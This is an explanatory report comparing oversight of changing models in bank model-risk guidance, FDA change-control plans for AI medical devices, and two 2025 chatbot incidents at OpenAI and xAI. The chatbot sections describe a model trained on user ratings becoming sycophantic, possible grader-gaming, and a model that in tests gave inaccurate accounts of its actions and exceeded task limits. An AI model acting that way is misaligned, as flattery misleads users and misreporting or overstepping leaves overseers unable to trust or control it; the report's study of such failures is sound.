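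Through ongoing monitoring, staff look for changes that could make the model less reliable. If the bank starts advertising on a price-comparison website, for example, it may attract applicants unlike those in the training data. Under the 2011 guidance, staff also check that the inputs remain accurate and that only approved people can alter the code. They may compare the results with those of another model, but both models can agree and still be wrong, because they may have learned from the same flawed records.

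### Using a model before validation is finished

The 2026 guidance states that validation generally comes before first use, but it allows exceptions in cases such as an urgent business need. In those cases, the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

The 2011 guidance was stricter. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or use it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies were resolved. If the data needed for validation did not yet exist, the bank had to document the gap, report it to users and senior managers, and add other controls. Risk-control staff could grant temporary exceptions, subject to controls such as a deadline for finishing the work. The 2026 text doesn't mention a deadline, although a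 bank can still set one.

For the loan model, a sensible exception might cap total lending at $20 million, require an underwriter to review every approval, and end after 90 days unless the validators have finished. Without an end date, a temporary exception can become permanent because nobody revisits it.

### When the bank buys the model

Many banks buy models from vendors, which may keep their code, training data and methods secret. Under both versions of the guidance, the bank still has to validate the model and monitor its performance. The bank, as deployer, answers to its regulator for how it uses the model.

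The 2011 guidance explains how a bank can review a vendor's model with limited access to it. The bank should ask the vendor for evidence of how the model was designed and tested, a description of the data, and a list of known limitations. It can then change details in sample applications to see how the score changes, and compare the results with those of a simpler model of its own. Most importantly, it can check the vendor's predictions against what happened to its own borrowers. These tests can show that a model performs badly for the bank's customers, but they may not show why.

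The bank should also document any changes it makes to suit its own business, and plan for the vendor closing or ending the contract. Outside specialists can carry out the validation, but under the 2011 guidance someone inside the bank had to be able to understand and evaluate their results.

A contract may let the bank recover some of its losses from the vendor, but the American Banker article reports that vendors cap their liability at twelve months of fees. If a faulty model leads to loan losses far above that cap, the bank bears most of them.

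### What changed in 2026

The new guidance is shorter and leaves more decisions to banks. The table draws partly on a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Complex quantitative methods only, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
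| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence of validation | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | More weight on the quality of the review than on organisational structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific exclusion | Excluded |

The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. A bank of any size can apply lighter checks to a model it considers immaterial, based on the model's purpose and effect on business decisions.

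The 2026 guidance excludes only agentic AI and generative AI, which produces content such as text. The loan model predicts defaults from a table of past cases, so the guidance still applies to it, even if AutoML software built it.

The largest change is in enforcement. The agencies state that failing to follow the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. If an examiner finds that the loan model's validators report to the head of lending, the examiner can't criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance, but could act if the arrangement contributed to an unsafe practice. In Bovens's terms, the regulator can still question the bank, but is less likely to impose consequences until the risk is serious.

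### Reasons and objections

The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC also presented the change as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. It had already told community banks in October 2025 that they did not need to validate models every year, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Reduces Regulatory Burden on Community Banks Ahead of Broader Industry Reforms*. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, had argued before taking office that regulators since 2008 had sometimes tried to eliminate risk instead of managing it, and that this had affected the cost and availability of credit.

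Banks had wanted changes too. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025), the American Bankers Association asked for an update to reflect new technology and for public comment on it. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) writes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. This supports the complaint that the guidance had become too rigid, although the association represents banks and the firm advises them, and banks benefit from looser expectations.

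The American Banker article accepts that the old guidance fitted large language models poorly, but objects that the agencies removed one framework for these systems without supplying another. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner and an independent validator. AI agents, however, often work in chains, with one agent acting on another's output, so a bank might make someone responsible for each agent but nobody responsible for the whole chain.

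The agencies said they excluded the technology because it is new and changing quickly. That is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it also makes independent review more important. A bank could have explicit principles for validating its ordinary loan model but none specific to a less predictable AI system that makes the same decision. As Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, the exclusion doesn't remove the bank's duty to control the AI system. Under the guidance, banks should use their wider risk management to choose controls for tools it doesn't cover.

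### Later guidance on AI

In April 2026 the agencies promised to publish "in the near future" a request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. They had asked banks about similar matters in 2021, including whether the rules needed clarifying. They do not appear to have published the new request by late November 2026. The FDIC separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology, and mentioned agentic AI.

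Examiners have also asked banks directly about AI. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking about lending, vendors, human oversight and "kill switches". By October they were also asking how banks approve, audit and shut down AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

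The OCC went further on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", which the federal government adopted in October to replace "AI". The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can move money may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

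According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the framework also states that a human reviewer should have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the system does. Merely clicking an approval button may not count as meaningful oversight. By including capacity, the framework partly addresses reviewers' workload, a gap in the earlier guidance.

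The framework creates no new requirements and applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), notes that departing from it does not by itself justify a formal finding against a bank. But the firm adds that banks may need records of approvals and interventions to show that their human oversight worked.

### Models that retrain often

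An annual review works best when the model changes little during the year. If the loan model retrains every night, validators will never see most of its versions.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should validate material changes to a model before using them, but the guidance doesn't specify when automatic retraining counts as material. If every retraining counts, a model that retrains daily needs daily validation, but if none does, the model can change substantially without review. The 2026 guidance lets the frequency of validation depend on how often and how much a model changes. Banks can therefore look for a better arrangement, though the guidance doesn't give them a particular method.

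Banks could validate the retraining procedure, much as medical-device regulators can approve a plan for future updates. Validators would examine which data the pipeline may use, which settings it may change and which automated checks each version must pass. A person would review larger changes. The checks should compare each new version with both the previous night's version and the last one that people validated. If the average predicted default rate fell by 0.05 percentage points a night, each change would pass a nightly limit of 0.2 points, but after 40 nights the rate would have fallen from 6 to 4 per cent.

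Slow outcomes make this harder. Each version scores one day's applicants, and the bank learns how many defaulted two years later, when the pipeline has already produced more than 700 newer versions. If the bank recorded which version scored each applicant, outcomes analysis can still test whether the procedure tends to produce good models, but it comes too late to stop a bad version.

When a bank buys a model, the vendor may decide when it changes. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks validating a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or outside suppliers can alter its behaviour. In its framework, the OCC encourages banks to consider whether vendors must give advance notice of material changes. Validators could then test the new version before it reaches customers.

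A bank can also retrain its loan model less often. Data on two-year defaults arrives slowly, so retraining every three months might reduce accuracy only slightly, and it would give validators time to examine each version before the bank uses it.

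## Medical devices: approving the rules for future updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can go on sale, is more definite than bank regulators about when a retrained model needs a new review. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new review each time, as long as it makes them in the way the plan describes.

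### Why retraining didn't fit the old system

The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This works well for an artificial hip but less well for a model that its maker wants to retrain as new scans come in.

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k), a process in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices between 1995 and June 2026, 1,553 of them through 510(k). High-risk devices need a fuller process called premarket approval, and some new types of lower-risk device go through De Novo classification.

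A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) submission for any change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can have such an effect even when engineers change nothing else in the software, because it may change the model's answer for any patient. A company that retrained every three months might have to file four submissions a year. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that this could create a bottleneck and delay improvements that would help patients.

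Manufacturers could avoid the submissions by never retraining. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found only six FDA-authorised devices with a recorded retraining. But a model that is never retrained can also become unsafe if its input data drift, for instance when hospitals buy new scanners.

The FDA proposed change control plans in 2019. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new 510(k) submission or supplement to a premarket approval. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements, instructions for using the device safely as it changes, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended.

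The FDA set out its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version, under the same title, in August 2025. The FDA's summary of the 2025 version describes the same three parts as the 2024 text, which gives detailed advice on testing, updates and monitoring. The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach that meets the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must follow it.

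### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects afterwards. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These might include retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, accepting images from another model of scanner, or adding an input such as age. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a tool checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its maker trains it to find collapsed lungs too. Even if the new function performs equally well, the maker needs a new submission because the plan didn't include it.

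The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect and label data for each change, retrain the model, evaluate the result, release the update, and inform users. It also sets the acceptance criteria, the scores an update has to reach, before anyone knows how the update will perform. The model's developers can't use the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

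Each new version should be compared with both the original device and the most recent version to guard against the slow decline described in the bank example.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol will control those risks. The manufacturer also considers the changes together, because an X-ray tool might work well after retraining alone or with a new scanner alone, but perform badly after both changes.

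### An X-ray tool that improves on one measure

A hypothetical tool checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every image. The tool's sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung that it flags, and its specificity is the share of X-rays without one that it does not flag.

The manufacturer's plan allows retraining, but the manufacturer can release an update only if the updated model reaches at least 90 per cent sensitivity and at least 86 per cent specificity on a sealed test set. The set contains 2,000 X-rays, of which 200 show a collapsed lung.

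| | Minimum in the plan | Original version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Collapsed lungs flagged, out of 200 | 180 | 184 | 190 |
| Specificity | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| False alarms among the other 1,800 | 252 | 216 | 288 |

The retrained version fails on specificity, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Its high sensitivity doesn't compensate, because the plan requires it to pass on both measures. The low specificity score is also unlikely to be due to chance, since with 1,800 X-rays, a version whose true specificity was 86 per cent would score 84 per cent or lower less than one time in a hundred.

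The specificity limit matters more than it appears to from the table, because collapsed lungs are much rarer in hospitals than in the test set. If they appear on 2 per cent of X-rays, the retrained version would find six more collapsed lungs than the original in every 10,000 images and raise 392 more false alarms. Each false alarm moves an image ahead of other patients' images, some of which may show urgent conditions that the tool doesn't detect. A doctor might still think that finding six more collapsed lungs is worth the extra false alarms. The manufacturer can make that argument to the FDA, but it can't lower the limit on its own after seeing the result.

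Under the FDA's recommendations, the company should record the failure and leave the original version in use. It can then look for the cause. If the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty file conversion that damaged some of the test images, the company can repair the files and repeat the test. Repeating the test won't help if the model itself caused the failure.

The company could also try to fix the model. Tools like this usually score each image and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the tool would miss more collapsed lungs. Because sensitivity is five points above the minimum, the company might find a threshold that satisfies both limits. The plan would have to allow this change, and engineers would have to choose the threshold without using the sealed test set.

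Repeated attempts weaken the test even if nobody sees the images. A version with a true specificity of 85 per cent has about a 12 per cent chance of scoring 86 per cent or higher on this set. If the company tried ten such versions and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 70 per cent. The FDA asks manufacturers how they'll prevent bias when they reuse test data. This company could limit the number of attempts or keep a second sealed set for the final version.

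If the company still prefers the version with 95 per cent sensitivity, it can make a new submission asking the FDA to authorise that version, change the plan's specificity limit, or both. The FDA would concentrate on what had changed, but the company would have to wait for a decision before releasing the version.

### Automatic updates and local updates

A plan should specify whether updates will be manual or automatic. A manual update requires someone to review the result or take some other step before release, whereas software makes an automatic update on its own. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software can change the model.

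For the X-ray tool, an automated gate could enforce the two limits in either case, but only manual release would give an employee the chance to notice that nearly all the new false alarms came from one hospital.

The plan should also specify whether an update is global, with every hospital getting the same version, or local. A local update might adapt the tool to one hospital's scanners or patients, and the plan has to explain which local conditions justify it. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings so that it works better for a particular group of patients, and releases the new version only at the relevant sites.

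Local updates can make a model more accurate, but they're harder to test. A small hospital might have only 20 X-rays of collapsed lungs to set aside for testing, so a single X-ray can decide the result. The tool passes if it flags 18 of the 20, a sensitivity of 90 per cent, but fails if it flags 17, which is 85 per cent. The manufacturer also has to include every hospital's version in its model registry.

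### Who answers for an update

The FDA is responsible for deciding whether to authorise the plan. It must determine whether the device would be safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to an existing device, with every change in the plan. If it can't resolve its concerns about the plan, it can authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. If an 86 per cent limit on specificity turns out to be too low, people can fairly ask the FDA why it accepted that limit.

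The manufacturer is responsible for following the plan. It collects the data, runs the tests, decides whether the update passes, and keeps the records. Unlike a bank's model developers, it doesn't have to persuade a separate reviewer before each update covered by the plan. The FDA can examine the evidence later, but by then the update may already have affected patients. The manufacturer also has to monitor the device and keep its labelling accurate. The FDA recommends telling users that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

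The hospital is responsible for how it uses the tool. It may have to install updates, tell radiologists about them and make sure staff can handle the number of alarms. The FDA wrote the guidance for manufacturers, so a hospital's duties come mainly from its own policies, professional standards and the law of negligence. Radiologists remain responsible for their own readings, but they can't fairly be blamed for a drop in specificity that nobody told them about, which is why the release notes matter. The FDA asks manufacturers whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update, or decline the update.

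If the manufacturer released the 84 per cent version anyway, the FDA would treat this as a deviation from the plan, which generally makes a device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the Act. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, even if it hasn't hurt anyone, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court injunction. The manufacturer must also follow the agreed method, even if the results are good. In the ventilator example, it would need a new submission if it had to determine the correct answers in the test data by a method other than the one in the protocol.

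A manufacturer does not have to make a planned change, and it may send the FDA a new submission instead of using the plan. Some modifications still require a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of the August 2025 guidance.

### How many devices have plans, and how one update performed

Most AI devices don't have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 (16.7 per cent) of the 168 devices it examined from 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a later research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers weren't using plans, and called this a "missed opportunity". These figures don't show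 how many updates manufacturers have released under their plans.

Published evidence on the updates themselves is limited. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only CT scans. Under its plan, the manufacturer added a second model that also used the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When that information was missing, the software used the first version.

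The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version identified 34 of the 83 and the second identified 37, so sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent. Specificity rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers present the update mainly as evidence that performance did not get worse. Both versions found only 11.8 per cent of the mildest cases, those in patients whose lung capacity was still good.

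The plan required the company to show that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one. That limit is generous for a device with a sensitivity of 41 per cent, because after a ten-point fall it would miss about a quarter of the cases it had been finding. The plausible range for the actual change in sensitivity was well within the limit, from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better.

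Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. But data from these patients had also supported the first version's authorisation, so the company already knew how that version had performed on them. The scans came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so they are weak evidence of how the update performs in hospitals now. At least one author is also affiliated with the manufacturer. The study shows that a company can carry out a planned update and test it against criteria set in advance, but one update can't show whether such plans generally keep patients safe.

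### Failures that nobody planned for

The main objection to these plans is that a manufacturer has to predict its changes when it first applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, which discusses a proposal for similar plans in EU device law, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often can't. (The EU AI Act already exempts changes specified in advance from a new assessment.) When a useful change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer has to make a new submission, which delays the improvement but lets a regulator examine it.

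An update that satisfies the plan but still contains a fault is more dangerous. Suppose hospitals start using a new portable X-ray machine whose images are slightly darker. The sealed test set contains none of these images, so the manufacturer could follow its plan exactly and produce a retrained version that scores 92 per cent on sensitivity and 88 per cent on specificity but misses many collapsed lungs on the new machine.

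The FDA's recommendations offer some protection. Under them, manufacturers should explain how they will replace old data to reflect current patients, and which high-risk groups and types of image they will test separately. They should also describe how they will track diagnostic errors and respond to unexpected faults. *From Bench to Bedside* describes further draft guidance from 2025 on detecting drift and safety problems after release. But many of these safeguards appear in the 2024 text as questions for manufacturers to consider, such as whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version. A manufacturer can also argue that its device doesn't need special monitoring.

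The objection is more serious the longer a fault would go unnoticed. With the X-ray tool, the radiologist reads every image, so the manufacturer could compare the tool's flags with radiologists' reports within days, and a rollback would limit the harm. When a diagnosis takes months to confirm, the manufacturer has no such early warning. The FDA has good reason to authorise only narrow changes for such devices and to require a rollback plan in advance.

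Generative AI makes changes harder to predict. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. Such a device can change when its maker alters the underlying model, the prompts or the sources it searches. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would leave more faults for hospitals and patients to discover, so it would be hard to justify unless monitoring were mandatory.

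Developers can also use a language model as a judge to grade a device's answers and choose which change to make. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for these judges, and that the agency's August paper doesn't specify what evidence a change selected by one would need. If the same judge both chooses and tests an update, its mistakes can pass straight into the device. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such update, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested how practical this would be.

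## Two chatbot changes in 2025: a human warning overruled and a review skipped

In 2025, a US company could change its chatbot without asking a regulator, so the only checks before release were its own. In April, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT despite doubts among its testers. In May, someone changed the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, without the review that the company required.

### How OpenAI trained the update

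The April update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of what went wrong. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It describes how engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in one updated model.

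The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes answers to prompts, and OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely, so the weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the chatbot's behaviour.

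For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily).

Giving users' ratings a little more weight can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.74.

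Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer.

### What the checks found

OpenAI had four main kinds of checks before release. Offline tests scored the model on fixed sets of prompts. Safety tests mostly checked whether it might help malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts talked to the model, a step the company informally called a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one.

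*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. One version, known internally as HH, stood out.

| Check | Result for HH | Power to stop the launch |
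|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | No stated threshold |
| Safety tests | Among the best candidates | Yes, mainly over misuse |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | None agreed in advance |
| A/B test | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily | No stated threshold |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of its release process. It could have tested for sycophancy earlier. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

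Accounts differ on how clear the human warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but nobody recorded it as a test result. In that case, whoever approved the launch may have received a vaguer warning than the one the testers were discussing.

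### Why the favourable numbers won

OpenAI decided to launch because users in the trial had responded well. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the company's account, Willison (2025) says OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks.

The trial's results probably looked stronger than they were. If 20,000 people had compared the two versions and 52 per cent had preferred the new one, HH, the margin of error would have been less than one percentage point. OpenAI could then have been almost certain that users preferred HH, but even a larger trial wouldn't have shown whether they preferred it for better answers or more flattering ones.

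The trial was also a poor check on this fault in training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well at both stages.

The testers, by contrast, had a feeling they couldn't quantify. Commercial goals may have made it easier to set aside, because by April the product team considered the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT an important measure. Still, OpenAI had some reason to overrule the testers. Experienced testers may dislike something about many updates, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague complaint would let a few people's taste block improvements that users wanted. OpenAI's more serious mistake was having no agreed way to investigate such a complaint before launch.

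### Advisory and blocking checkpoints

OpenAI's expert testing was advisory in Jarmak's sense, because the company could launch without resolving the testers' doubts. A blocking checkpoint, by contrast, stops a release until the reviewers agree or someone with authority formally overrides them. OpenAI's safety tests for misuse could block a launch, but the company used its tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception more to track progress than to decide whether to launch.

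The company could let testers delay a launch for three days on the basis of a vague warning, while colleagues turn the complaint into a measurement. They might write 200 prompts in which a user proposes an obviously bad plan, then count how often each version endorses it. If the old version endorsed 30 plans and the new one 70, the launch team could weigh that difference against the A/B results. If there were no difference, the launch could go ahead. Anyone who wanted to override the delay would have to give a signed, written reason. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so delaying each by three days would have added only about two weeks in total.

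### The rollback and what OpenAI promised

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the new version could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot along with each user's message. This reduced the problem quickly, but changing a prompt usually affects behaviour less than retraining does. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

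That version, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by returning to an older version.

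OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on human judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

### How far OpenAI kept its promises

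OpenAI did begin measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if similar software graded the tests, some of the improvement might reflect the model learning what the grader rewards. The card's sycophancy section does not specify a score that would have stopped the release.

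Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer, though they covered a different problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues. It still failed to detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests, including one for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

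The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions and exceeded the limits of its tasks. Deception was among the problems OpenAI had promised would block a launch, although the company doesn't appear to have linked shelving the model to that promise. The decision was also easier than the one in April 2025, because the tests had detected the problem. It is unknown whether OpenAI would stop a launch when its tests look good and only its testers are uneasy.

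When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o, but users protested and it restored the model for paying customers within days, according to Fortune (2026). It finally retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures that had made HH look like the best candidate.

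### The change to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok then began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including a reply to a user who had asked about business software.

xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on changes, add controls to prevent employees from altering a prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

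xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Another failure followed less than two months after the new remedies, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI traced these to a software update on the night of 7 July that had accidentally added outdated instructions, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The company didn't claim that anyone had bypassed a review this time, so the July failure doesn't show that the new controls on prompts had failed. It does show that they were too narrow, because other code could also change the instructions that Grok received.

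The monitoring looks weaker. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot at about three in the afternoon. Staff had noticed the bad replies that morning, so at least part of the delay came after they knew about the problem.

### Why the two companies needed different remedies

At OpenAI, different people met different conditions for effective oversight. The testers had some of the necessary information, because they had used the model and noticed that something was wrong, but they had no power to stop the launch. Whoever approved it had that power but lacked a measurement of sycophancy. The approvers' intentions are harder to judge from outside, although people assessed on how often users return have a reason to welcome an increase. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone lacked self-control, the remaining condition.

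*Don't blame me* suggests that an overseer's limited influence may matter less when oversight is meant to improve performance than when it is meant to prevent harm. OpenAI's vibe checks served both purposes. An advisory role is enough when testers think a chatbot sounds too formal, but not when they think it may be encouraging users' worst ideas.

xAI's official process had a blocking checkpoint, but the software didn't enforce it. The change took effect without review, and the reviewers probably didn't know about it, so more care on their part wouldn't have helped. The system needed to reject any prompt change without a recorded approval, including changes made through other code.

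Such a rule also has to work in an emergency. OpenAI's late-night prompt change reduced harm while its engineers prepared the rollback, and waiting for a review at Monday's meeting would have prolonged the problem. A second employee on call could approve an urgent change within minutes. That employee would need the authority to refuse a senior colleague, including the company's owner if he edits the prompt himself. In July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

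### Who was answerable

OpenAI's testers did what their advisory role allowed. The people who approved the launch should answer for giving too little weight to the testers' warning. Senior managers should answer for running a release process without a sycophancy test or a rule for handling testers' objections. OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company for the wrong decision, but its account doesn't identify who made it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as the person overseeing the update, but they don't establish who gave final approval.

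If an xAI employee knowingly broke the rules, that person is responsible, but so is the company for having a system that let one person change Grok's answers across X without approval. The company's responsibility was greater in May than in February, because by then it knew this could happen. xAI didn't name anyone or disclose what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes. A manager may have held someone to account privately, but outsiders can't tell.

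Neither company's statement amounted to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the public, unlike a court, couldn't question the company or impose consequences. Nearly a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI centre on GPT-4o, according to Futurism, some of them for wrongful death. They concern more than the April update, which was in full use for only a few days, so withdrawing that update doesn't resolve the claims about other versions.

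### What users could have known

OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained little detail. Altman posted that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Someone whose business plan suddenly received lavish praise couldn't easily tell whether the plan was good or the chatbot had changed. The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't help much, since it gave users no reason to suspect that the mistakes would tend to flatter them. Many noticed the change only because people compared strange answers in public. This worked less well for private conversations about a person's health or marriage than for absurd café ideas.

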